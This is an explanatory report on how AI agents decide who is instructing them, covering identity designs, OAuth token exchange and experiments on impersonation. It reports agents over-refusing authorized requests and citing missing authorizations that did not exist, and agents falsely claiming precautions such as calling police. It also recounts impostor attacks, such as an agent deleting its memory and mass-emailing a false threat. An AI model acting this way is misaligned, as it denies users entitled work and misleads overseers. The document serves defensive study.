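An administrator can also give people named roles. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that a role can only narrow the permissions a connection already has. The gateway determines which permission each request needs before carrying it out. This goes beyond what the April audit found, at least for people who sign in to the gateway. But roles are off unless someone configures them, and the developers present them as a way to organise collaboration among people who already trust each other.

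### Giving the agent an identity of its own

By working under its own accounts in shared channels, Anthropic's Claude Tag avoids the question of whether Slack's Alice is the same person as GitHub's Alice. Anthropic's *Agent identity* describes what happens when someone in a channel asks it to chart last week's sign-ups:

1. The request starts a session in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic creates for that Slack thread. The sandbox contains no passwords or keys.
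2. When Claude needs data from a company system, its request goes through a checkpoint called Agent Proxy, which compares the destination with rules that an administrator has set.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy attaches the credential for the agent's own account on that system. The model never sees the credential.
4. Claude posts the result in the thread under its own name.

Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on who made the request. Administrators attach sets of permissions to a channel, so the same request may succeed in the engineers' channel and fail in a general one. Bob gains nothing in a channel by changing his display name to Alice's, since Alice has no extra permissions there.

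Access now depends entirely on channel membership. An administrator has to set permissions that suit the least trusted member, and anyone who can add people to the channel can in effect give them access to the company's systems. If Alice wants Claude to open the payroll file, she needs a channel where every member is allowed to see it.

It is also harder to trace who requested an action from a connected system's log, because the action appears under the agent's account. Security staff can monitor one familiar account, which Anthropic considers an advantage, but they have to find the Slack conversation to learn who made the request. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub, link back to the Slack thread. Anthropic doesn't mention such a link for other tools.

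In direct messages, Claude uses the person's own account, so the Slack account must again be linked to the correct claude.ai account. Someone at Alice's unlocked computer therefore has more to gain from a direct message than from a channel. Pull requests from direct messages still appear under Claude's name, even though the session can work only with repositories connected to the user's own account.

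### Merging profiles automatically

Products for sales and customer support often combine a person's identifiers into one profile, as Twilio's does. They may link the identifiers through a company directory record, a matching email address, a code sent to a phone, or a score that adds up several weaker matches. Customers then don't have to repeat themselves, and operators don't have to enter the links by hand.

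These methods rely on different evidence. A directory record is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the directory, a weakness that nOAuth attacks exploited. An email address may be only what the sender stated, as it was at ServiceNow. A code shows who can currently read messages to a phone number. An impostor can raise a match score by copying the details it is based on, which is a weakness of all record linkage. If the product keeps only the finished profile, an agent can't tell which method produced a link, and may treat a guess based on a name and a postcode like a link that Alice confirmed by logging in to both accounts.

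The amount of evidence needed to merge profiles also depends on the harm a wrong merge could do. A shop that uses profiles only to recommend shoes can reasonably merge them on moderate evidence, because showing a list to the wrong customer does little harm. If the shop later lets an agent issue refunds from the same profiles, a wrong merge could do more harm, but the evidence behind the old links is no stronger. The shop would need to review those links or require a step-up check before each refund.

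### Carrying the person through to the tool

Bob's request reached the file store under the agent's name. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020 known as RFC 8693, can keep both names on such a request. A token is a credential that a service accepts for a limited time. The exchange works like this:

1. Alice logs in, and the runtime receives a token that identifies her.
2. Before calling the file store, the runtime sends this token to an authorization server as the "subject", along with a token that identifies the agent as the "actor".
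3. If the server's policy lets this agent act for Alice, it issues a new token with separate fields for the two.
4. The file store reads both fields. It can let Alice open the payroll file herself and refuse when her agent asks on her behalf.

The new token is a practical version of the compound principal "Agent for Alice" that Lampson and colleagues described. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token names only Alice and the file store can't tell her from her agent, so token exchange doesn't guarantee that the token names both. If one agent passes a task to another, the token can list the whole chain of actors, but a service should base its decision only on the subject and the current actor and treat the earlier actors as information only.

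Token exchange lets a confused deputy say for whom it is acting, but the deputy still has to find out who that is. Bob's Telegram message arrives without a token, so the runtime has to decide whose stored token to use, normally by looking him up in a table of linked accounts. If the table wrongly assigns Bob's Telegram account to Alice, the exchange will produce a valid token that names Alice. The file store will then trust a false identity, which may be worse than having none. Even a correct token shows only that Alice logged in at some point, not that she asked for this file, and a model that has followed instructions hidden in a document can use it just as well.

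Cross-app access, which the login company Okta promotes, applies the idea across a company's applications. Normally Alice would approve each connection between two applications on a consent screen. With cross-app access, the IT department approves connections centrally instead, so she may not know that an agent can reach her files. To connect two applications, the company's identity provider confirms her identity to the second, which issues a token to the first. This avoids matching accounts by email address if both applications use the same identity provider and identify her by its stable identifier. It doesn't cover her Discord account, which the company doesn't manage.

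A different safeguard applies when a tool needs Alice to log in through a browser. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's server send the user a login link. Bob could start the process and pass his link to Alice, and if she approved access, his session would gain access to her account. Researchers found the same kind of weakness on integration platforms. The protocol therefore requires the server to check that the person who opens the link is the one whose request produced it, for instance by comparing the identity in the browser's login with the identity behind the request.

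The check works if the server can identify the person behind the request. An agent that serves a whole team may connect to the server under a single login, and then the check can't distinguish Alice's messages from Bob's. It also can't detect someone else using Alice's browser while she is logged in.

In all three designs, the proof of identity starts with a login outside the chat. Kodathala's aiAuthZ has users sign each message, which attaches the proof to the instruction itself. In his tests, it blocked every attack unless the agent had other tools with which to bypass it. Signing removes the need to guess the sender's identity from a chat account, but an ordinary Telegram message from Alice's phone isn't enough, because it isn't signed with her key. The gateway also verifies only the key, so malware on Alice's laptop could sign a message as her, as could a colleague who had borrowed it.

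The token exchange standard is finished and available in many login products. In 2025, the format behind cross-app access became a draft of the OAuth working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and asked for public comments. These efforts mostly concern how to identify an agent and pass on a user's authority once a login has established who the user is. An agent that takes instructions by Telegram, email and text message still needs a person or a rule to connect those accounts with the login.

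## Experiments on whether language models can tell who is instructing them

If no person or rule has connected a chat account to a login, an agent may leave it to the language model to work out who is writing. Researchers have tested models on this, but their experiments measure different abilities. In some, the model has to notice an impostor. In others, the runtime correctly states who everyone is, and the model only has to act accordingly. A model could do well when told that Bob is writing and still be unable to tell Bob from a stranger who uses his name.

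### One impostor in two channels

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Ash, the agent that obeyed a changed display name, used Kimi K2.5 and was owned by a researcher named Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to keep dealing with that person and referred them to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's user ID had not changed.

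The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and this time Ash obeyed. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people. The researcher could also change the agent's name and reassign administrative access to it.

The account had the same user ID in both channels, but Ash had lost the earlier conversation, including its own warning about this person. In the first channel, Ash could see one ID under two names, but in the private channel it had nothing to compare the ID with and inferred, mainly from the display name and tone, that the sender was Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID, as well as the display name, in the agent's standing instructions. Ash could then have compared IDs in any Discord channel without remembering the earlier exchange, although this would not have helped against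 an impostor who wrote by email.

The refusal in the first channel is therefore weak evidence that Ash could recognise its owner, because Ash only had to recognise an account it had already turned away. If an impostor had started in a private channel, Ash would have had no earlier rejection to rely on.

The method worked again after the two-week trial. In a private channel, a researcher posing as Chris falsely claimed that a named man was threatening him and told Ash to spread the news. Ash merged the impostor's identity with Chris's and emailed its full list of contacts, including people who had never dealt with the impostor. Within minutes, people in the laboratory were asking about the message.

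Neither success can be used to estimate a failure rate, because several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel method, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

### Asking the account under suspicion

Two of the other agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy. Another researcher emailed them from his own address and claimed to be Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he had recovered his credentials.

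Both agents refused, which was correct because the story was false. But they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account, and they treated the reply that he was still their creator as proof. A thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A claim of identity sent from an account can't rule out that the account was stolen, just as it can't link a new account to its supposed owner.

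Each agent also took the other's agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the same Discord account, so both would have been wrong if someone had stolen it.

The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug reasonably rejected these because the sender would be choosing what counted as proof. But if the story had been true, the agents would have kept obeying the thief, and the real Andy would have had no way to convince them. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often cannot reach a trusted third party outside the platforms that may be compromised.

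### A test that the model sets and grades

A model may also try to settle the question by examining the sender. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, put the same false claim to five models:

1. The user claimed to be one of the model's original developers and asked whether it could verify this.
2. The user asked the model to write questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user.
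3. The user answered them, and the model gave a verdict.

| Model | The bare claim | The test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Set questions, but only to assess knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Claude | Rejected | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Set and graded one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Set and graded one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Set and graded one | Accepted the claim |

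Abbas and Xu prepared the answers from published information about each model family and detailed explanations of the engineering involved. They supplied no employee record, company login or signed statement, so the three models that first rejected the claim and later accepted it had received only text in between.

Knowing about a system does not prove that someone built it, because other people can learn the same facts from public documents, leaks, colleagues or another language model. Harder questions do not solve this, because the model has no record of the right answers. Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details, and it evaluated the replies by whether a developer would plausibly know such things, a test that an invented answer can pass. A real developer might do worse than an impostor, since the developer has a reason not to reveal confidential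 details.

An agent can ask Alice about last week's meeting and check her answer against its notes, but other people may also know the answer.

Abbas and Xu then asked Qwen and Mistral whether the "verified" status changed what they would disclose or which tools they would allow. Both said it did not. So the models could accept a false identity without granting it extra powers, at least by their own descriptions. But the experiment included no tools that could carry out a privileged action, and a model's description of its permissions is weaker evidence than a record of how it uses them.

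The one change in Llama's behaviour was that it began to claim it could see its own settings and the system it was running on. Some of these claims did not match the computer Abbas and Xu were using. Llama still refused requests for passwords, server names and internal addresses.

A false verdict could do more harm in an agent with a memory. If the runtime summarises the conversation and stores "verified developer", that may appear in a later prompt as an established fact. Abbas and Xu want every stored role to come with a record of who issued it, when it expires and how strong the evidence for it was, in fields that the model can't create or upgrade.

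They don't give version numbers for ChatGPT and Claude. They report one staged sequence for each model, with no repeated trials, and they ran a longer version with Llama. The result of three out of five therefore comes from five conversations, and a second attempt with any of these models might end differently.

### Impostors who pose as trusted contacts

Larger experiments use simulated attackers so that researchers can repeat an attack many times. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to simulated payment, shopping and messaging applications. Another language model, GPT-5.4, posed as somebody the user trusted and tried to obtain money or sensitive information. The attacker could only send messages and could not alter the agent's instructions or the output of its tools. The experiment included 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

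On the Chinese tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

The agents could check the attacker's story against the user's contacts and records, but on the Chinese tasks every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have. Checking more claims was not associated with better protection. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, and still lost money or information in 75.0% of tasks, while GPT-6 checked only 13.8%.

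The four levels of difficulty may be part of the explanation. At the two lowest levels, the agent can phone a family member, who will truthfully deny the story. At the third, it can't reach anyone. At the highest, accomplices control the channels the agent would use to check the story, and they confirm it. An agent that trusts their confirmation makes the same mistake as Doug and Mira.

Agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. Such an agent might seem careful from the conversation alone, so He and colleagues used the record of tool calls to determine whether an attack had succeeded.

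Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. When the attacker also included text meant to override the agent's instructions, the success rate was 45.0% even with the safety instructions.

In a second study, *Multimodal-SEA*, the same researchers (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models and let the attacker support its story with forged images, documents, videos and websites. Across 608 tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6-Sol. Adding the forged material raised the share of claims that agents checked from 54.7% to 65.1%, but it also raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.9% to 29.2%. The amount of checking is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent can identify someone.

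Claude Opus 5's low rate came with many wrongful refusals. On a separate set of 84 harmless tasks, it refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. An owner might find this too frustrating and switch off protections. The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and attacker models.

A support desk is a simpler test because the agent has a set procedure for verifying customers. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes three such tasks among its 35 on security problems. In one, an important customer urgently wants a refund without verification. In another, a caller claims a manager's authority to change the email address on an account. The third is a control in which a genuine customer completes the verification and asks for a refund.

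Across 14 models, the average attack success rate on these tasks was 4.0% when the agent worked alone and 16.9% when it talked to a simulated user. The second setting involved longer exchanges and gave the user more influence over events, so the increase can't be attributed to persuasion alone. The benchmark's overall pass and attack rates also add up to 100%, which suggests that it counts a failed run of the control task as a successful attack.

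The average depends heavily on which models it includes. When Aleksandrov and colleagues repeated the interactive tests with a smaller group of models that excluded the GPT-5 family, only 5.4% of runs on the identity tasks failed. If runs had failed independently at that rate, about 24% of five-run series would have contained at least one failure. Only 13% did, so the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of model and task. An impostor would therefore gain less from repeating a failed request than from finding a vulnerable model or request.

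A false claim of authority can also reach a model through its memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports results for 45 model versions from six companies, each with the same invented claim of authority in its stored notes. A company's later releases tended to resist the claim better than its earlier ones. But some models that never acted on the original wording did act on a different one, so resistance to one wording doesn't show that a model will resist others.

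### Using an identity that the runtime has verified

Siu and colleagues, who audited OpenClaw and three related runtimes, also tested what models do when given the information those runtimes leave out. Their benchmark, SudoBench, consists of paired scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete the tasks in it, and the memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a colleague. The two scenarios differ only in a label from the runtime that identifies who wrote the memo. The agent should send the list if the label shows that the writer is a verified colleague, but not if it names an outsider whose identity the runtime could not verify.

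Joint pass is the share of pairs in which a model acts in the first half and refrains in the second. A model that always obeys scores zero, and so does one that always refuses, though always refusing would earn a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks.

The benchmark has 135 pairs, 45 in each of three groups:

- The user asks for something directly, and the runtime's record either permits or forbids it. When it is forbidden, the agent risks becoming a confused deputy.
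- A document asks for something, and its author is either verified or not.
- A verified colleague's document asks for something, and the permissions for the session either cover it or don't.

Ten models took the test in April and May 2026. The information they received was a source label, which names an author and shows whether the runtime has verified them, or a capability list, which sets out the permitted actions, or both. These are the averages:

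| Information or check | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 54.4% | 63.2% | 20.1% |
| Capability lists | 83.3% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Both | 85.6% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| Both, with perfect blocking | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

Without any authorization information, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so it can pass only by responding differently to the same input. The 5.8% therefore reflects chance variation. The models carried out both requests in 55% of the pairs.

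Telling a model who is asking doesn't help if the model has no information about what that person is allowed to do. In the first group of pairs, giving the model a verified identifier for the user (the source-label condition) had no significant effect, while capability lists raised the joint pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8%.

The last row of the table assumes that the runtime blocks every unauthorized action. Joint pass then rises only to 63%, because blocking can't make a model carry out an authorized request it has declined. In every condition, the models failed 37–39% of authorized requests. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model objected that the material was sensitive, without mentioning any permission. In 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although the runtime had not indicated this.

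The failure rate somewhat overstates how often models refuse, because some runs ended when the model used up its five turns, for instance after trying to open a file the test did not supply. Excluding all runs that reached this limit, the models completed 66.7% of authorized requests when they had both kinds of information.

The models also erred in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. When given both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest joint pass, at 64.4%.

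In SudoBench, the runtime had already verified the user and nobody could tamper with its labels, so attacks on identity verification were out of scope. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model uses correct identity information, not whether it can work out who someone is. If a runtime wrongly linked a stranger's account to Alice, it would give the model Alice's name and permissions, and even a model with a perfect score would obey the stranger.

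Perfect blocking is also harder to build when the request comes from a document than when the user asks directly, because the runtime must first identify which text led the model to call the tool before it can look up the permission.

Siu and colleagues also placed forged labels and permissions inside documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed them, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. The forgeries were simple, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular model might succeed more often.

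*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution even about genuine labels. It tests ways to limit the influence of displayed identities in software that coordinates several agents. With the model MiniMax-M3, hiding the identities helped most consistently, while certifying them as genuine increased the harm in every runtime. This does not necessarily contradict SudoBench, where the labels came with instructions on how to use them. A certified name could make the model more trusting if nothing states what its holder may do.

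### Several people in one conversation

Chat interfaces for language models generally provide a single user role. When Alice and Bob share an agent, the format doesn't distinguish between them, so the runtime has to write their names into the text of the user messages. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models treated text from another source as if the user had written it.

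*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with several labelled speakers. In one task, people with different levels of authority gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which to follow. Among the best models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both following the wrong instructions and rejecting the right ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each scored 96.9. Carrying out the chosen instructions was harder when people disagreed, with GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy falling from 94.2% for compatible instructions to 86.8% for conflicting ones.

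Newer models were not always better at choosing. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 only 57.1 and GPT-5.4 74.4, and the score rose again with GPT-5.6-Sol. Formatting errors may explain some of this variation, because Yang and colleagues gave no credit for answers in the wrong format.

A second task resembles Alice's payroll problem. The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some people may see, and people without authorization sometimes claim to have it. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping those entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can do well on both.

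Protection often weakened as the conversation continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A test that ends after one refusal would miss this decline, which matters because an impostor can keep asking.

These tasks always gave the model each speaker's role and level of authority, so, like SudoBench, they measure what a model does with correct labels. The people were simulated, and their authority followed a simple ranking. Real authority is more complicated. For example, Bob may outrank Alice but have no right to change her payroll.

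In a shared conversation, an agent must also work out whether a remark is an instruction to it. If Alice writes "delete the old draft" in a group channel, she may be talking to Bob. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) studied this problem in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, using simulated three-dimensional rooms, each with two people and an agent. They worded some remarks so that they did not reveal who was meant, and told the model which way the speaker was facing.

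The researchers tested three open models small enough to run on one graphics card. They left one, nemotron3, out of the later analysis because it replied to 61.9% of remarks that were clearly meant for the other person. When the speaker faced the intended listener, giving one model the direction the speaker was facing raised its accuracy from 56% to 99.5%. When the speaker faced the wrong way, the two remaining models still went by the direction in 85–94% of cases. Warning one of them that the direction could be misleading helped only a little.

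It was not unreasonable for the model to follow the direction, since the words were deliberately ambiguous and gave it little else to go on. Still, the result shows that one cue can determine a model's answer almost by itself. A display name seems to have had a similar effect on Ash in the private channel, though Ash could have asked for better evidence.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues also found that models with both people's profiles gave better answers about the other person but revealed details that this person had not mentioned. One model did so in 45.3% of its answers. An agent can therefore identify everyone correctly and still violate one person's privacy by sharing their information with another.

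### Comparing the results

| Study | What the model had to do | Information about the sender | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Recognise its owner | Account details, with no owner's ID to compare | Individual cases |
| Abbas and Xu | Judge a claim to be its developer | The claim and answers to questions | Five models, no repeated trials |
| He and colleagues, text only | Resist someone posing as a contact | A story that tools could sometimes check | 320 tasks |
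| He and colleagues, with forged material | The same | A story with forged support | 608 tasks |
| Aleksandrov and colleagues | Insist on verification | A claim, and a verification procedure | Three tasks, repeated |
| Siu and colleagues | Apply permissions | Labels from the runtime, always correct | 135 pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Rank instructions and guard data | Names and authority, always correct | Simulated conversations |
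| Al-Ratrout and colleagues | Decide whether it was being addressed | Names and facing direction in some conditions | 1,200 turns |

GPT-5.6-Sol's results depended heavily on the design of the test. It protected confidential data almost perfectly when the prompt identified each speaker and set out the rules. When an impostor posed as a trusted contact with forged documents, attacks succeeded against it more often than against any of the six other models. The two tests also differ in length and in the attacker's goal, so identity labels may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the model's score in the first test is little guide to how it handles an unfamiliar account.

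Other results are more consistent. GPT-5.4 was cautious in both SudoBench and the test with a salary database, where it protected the data well but often failed to help people entitled to it. Every study that measured responses to legitimate requests found models that refused many of them. Such a model would rank highly on a benchmark that reports only successful attacks, although its owner would often find it useless.

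Bare claims also succeeded less often than claims with some apparent support. All five models rejected the bare claim "I am your developer", but three changed their verdict after grading a few answers. Forged documents made impostors more successful against agents that did more checking. In both experiments, the person making the claim supplied the extra evidence, and models often failed to discount it on that basis.

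Single demonstrations are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. Suppose an agent obeys an impostor in only one attempt out of 50. If twenty researchers each make three attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 70%. A team trying to break an agent will therefore probably find a failure even if failures are fairly rare. The private-channel method may also have worked almost every time, and we can't tell from the published cases which is true.

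A few refusals are just as uninformative. Even if the five models that rejected the bare claim all had the same failure rate, five refusals would be compatible with a rate of up to about 45%. The larger benchmarks give narrower estimates, but only for the scripts they test, and a real impostor can look for a request outside those scripts.

None of these experiments measures how often an agent correctly links accounts on different services. Ash's impostor moved between two channels on Discord, and the emails to Doug and Mira were a single case. SudoBench's paired design would suit such a test. A model could receive the same request from a new Discord account twice, once after Alice had named that account's user ID from her laptop and once after she had named a different one. Counting the errors in each case would give the rates of false splits and false merges, respectively.

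## Whose instructions an agent should follow when identifiers disagree

Suppose the runtime has correctly linked a Telegram account and a Discord account to Alice. The agent receives an instruction from one account to send a contract and an instruction from the other not to send it. Knowing that both accounts belong to Alice doesn't settle which instruction to follow, so the agent also needs a rule about where authority comes from. Two large developers of language models have published such rules.

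### The developers' published rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives each message a role, which determines how much authority its instructions have (OpenAI, 2025). System messages, which come from OpenAI, outrank messages from the developer who built the application, and those outrank messages from users. A few fixed rules in the Spec outrank all of these messages. Quoted text and anything a tool returns, such as a web page, have no authority unless someone with higher authority delegates it to them.

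The application assigns the role, so a user who types "I am the developer" has still sent a user message. This stops users from claiming the developer's authority, but it doesn't protect them from each other. If Alice and Bob both write in the user role and contradict each other, the later message wins, because the rule ranks messages by role and doesn't distinguish between people who share one. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user to confirm it before doing anything that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's examples are a pasted article with an instruction hidden in it and a tampered wiki page, and in both the user is genuine, so the model can ask them.

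OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new edition also has guidance on using past chats and memories, so anyone who can get text into an agent's memory may influence how the model reads later instructions. The rule about limiting side effects, such as deleted files and sent emails, moved from the top level, where nobody could override it, to the user level. An impostor whom the software accepts as the user could therefore tell the model to ignore it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but mentions a view that it changes little, given what users could already do.

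Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build on the model) and users. A person's role in the conversation determines which kind they are, so a developer who chats with her own product is both operator and user. An operator can tell Claude how much authority each user has. For example, one user could direct a project's design and another its budget.

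Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response for the whole group, as one would with 1,000 messages from people claiming to be Alice. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, and should examine requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

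Both companies leave identification to the business that deploys the model. That business has to authenticate people, decide whom each account represents and give the model the result.

### Authority by channel, by person or by role

On one view, an instruction's authority comes from the channel or session on which it arrives. OpenAI's message roles follow this view, as do the permissions that Anthropic's Claude Tag has in a shared Slack channel. The runtime has a record of which channel delivered a message but can only infer who wrote it. Because this approach doesn't link accounts, a stranger can't gain a user's authority through a mistaken link, and nobody has to record which accounts each user has.

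But people use more than one channel. If Alice withdraws a permission by email, it may stay in force on Telegram, and Bob can get around a block on his Slack account by sending a text message. Supporters could reply that an administrator should manage every channel from one place. OpenClaw's team mode allows this for scheduled jobs. An administrator signed in to its web interface can change any job, including one that someone else created from a chat service, without the runtime first having to match anyone's chat accounts. Managing permissions this way would help with Alice's withdrawal, but to block Bob everywhere, the administrator still has to know which accounts are his.

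Kodathala's gateway, which uses signed messages, gives authority to a verified person instead. This fits the idea of a principal as a unit of accountability, because Alice, unlike a Telegram channel, can be held responsible for an order. Permissions she grants or withdraws also take effect everywhere at once. But if ordinary linked accounts carry her full authority, anyone who takes over the least secure account gains all of it. Requiring a signature avoids this risk but loses much of the convenience.

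Linking identifiers also exposes connections that people want to hide. Alice might use one account at work and another, under a different name, in a support group for an illness. OpenAI's new rules address a similar risk between conversations. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant, and the model should not mention a pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. Even though the model has identified the user correctly, it could use what it knows in the wrong place. Linking Alice's two accounts would create more chances for that, and better evidence that both are hers wouldn't reduce the harm.

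A runtime could let either of Alice's accounts instruct the agent while keeping their conversations separate. Even then, anyone who could read the table linking the accounts would learn that both were hers. An agent should therefore link her accounts only when she asks, even if it could correctly guess the connection from her writing style. However, Bob can use the same rule to hide an account from a block.

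Claude's constitution is closest to the view that authority belongs to a person in a particular role, which Lampson and colleagues expressed in their access-control logic. Organisations already work this way. For example, whoever is currently finance director approves payments. A thief who steals an account then gets the authority of one role rather than all of its owner's authority.

Someone still has to establish who holds the role now, which is also a question of identity. It is often an easier one, since a sender can prove that she is one of the administrators without showing which one or revealing her other accounts. Roles help least in a very small company. If Alice is the finance director, the administrator and the only employee, and uses one account for all three roles, a thief with that account gets every role.

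A runtime can combine the three views by using the role to determine what the agent may do and the channel as evidence that the sender holds that role. Links between a person's accounts are most useful for taking permissions away. If the runtime wrongly links a stranger's account to Bob while blocking him, the stranger loses access for a while, but if it wrongly links the account to Alice while granting access, the stranger may get the payroll. Weaker evidence should therefore be enough for a link that can only remove permissions. None of the developers has published this approach, but it follows from comparing the losses.

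### Whether the model or the software should decide

OpenClaw's developers rely on the model only after other safeguards. They write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than exotic attacks.

OpenAI's own test results are another reason not to rely on the model alone. OpenAI found that its models complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests also cover matters such as tone and personality, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate is not the rate at which it obeys the wrong person, and newer models may do better. But sending the payroll file required odds of 10,000 to one that the sender was Alice, and a model that decided wrongly even once in a hundred cases would fall far short of that.

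The case for letting the model decide is that no programmer can foresee every request. A model can tell that "cancel it" refers to a restaurant booking and not a contract, or notice that a midnight payment to an unknown supplier is odd. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". But judging from context can go wrong when the model has to decide who is writing, as it did when the agent Ash mistook a renamed Discord account for its owner.

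The software should therefore determine the sender, the role and the permissions, and the model should work out what the sender means. The model may ask a question or decline, but its conclusions about the sender should never add permissions. Since models often refuse authorized requests, a refusal should lead to a question for Alice rather than just end the task.

The October 2025 Spec already suggests such a division for long tasks. OpenAI wanted the model and the user to agree on a scope, with the permitted tools, maximum cost and end time in a structured record the platform could enforce. Only the original user or developer could widen the scope. If Alice and Bob share a conversation, the model can't apply this rule unless the software tells it which of them was the original user.

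### Five requests to Alice's agent

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't publicly said how an agent should handle the following cases, so the advice is inferred from the three views. Alice's laptop, phone, Telegram account and Discord account are all linked to her.

| Request | Authority by channel | Authority by person | Authority by role | Step-up check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her Discord account asks when tomorrow's meeting starts | Answer if Discord may see the calendar | Answer | Answer from the calendar for that role | Not worth the interruption |
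| A new email address asks for a payment in her name | Refuse | Refuse until Alice is verified | Refuse until someone who may approve payments does so | Helps a great deal |
| An unknown number says "stop" | Ignore | Ignore until verified | Ignore until someone with the role confirms | Helps, but the agent should pause first |
| Telegram says to send a contract, Discord says not to | Each order is valid in its own session | Follow the later order | Follow the account with authority over contracts | Helps if it uses a third identifier |
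| Her Telegram account asks the agent to link a new phone number | Treat the number as a separate channel | Link it after proof | Link it for one role | Essential |

Even answering the meeting question can reveal too much. Suppose Alice asks it in a Discord channel that her colleagues can read, and her first appointment tomorrow is a clinic visit on her family calendar. An agent that follows the person may search her work and family calendars together and reveal the visit to her colleagues. It can avoid this by following the role and searching only the work calendar, which needs no extra check and gives Alice the answer she wanted.

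In the payment case, the email's authority depends largely on how it reaches the model. Under OpenAI's Spec, an email that the agent reads through a mailbox tool has no authority, but the same email has a user's authority if the runtime delivers it as a user message. A developer who connects an inbox to an agent chooses between these two arrangements, perhaps without realising that this is a decision about identity.

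The agent should ask Alice to confirm on her laptop, not by replying to the new address, and show her the payee, bank account and amount. Her approval should cover only that payment, just as OpenClaw ties approval to run a command to the exact request. In OpenClaw's team mode, someone can suggest a message in a session, and if a colleague accepts it, OpenClaw runs it with the colleague's access and under the colleague's name. The agent could likewise treat the email as a suggestion that has no effect until Alice accepts it. But her confirmation shows only that she agreed to pay, and a convincing false invoice could deceive her too.

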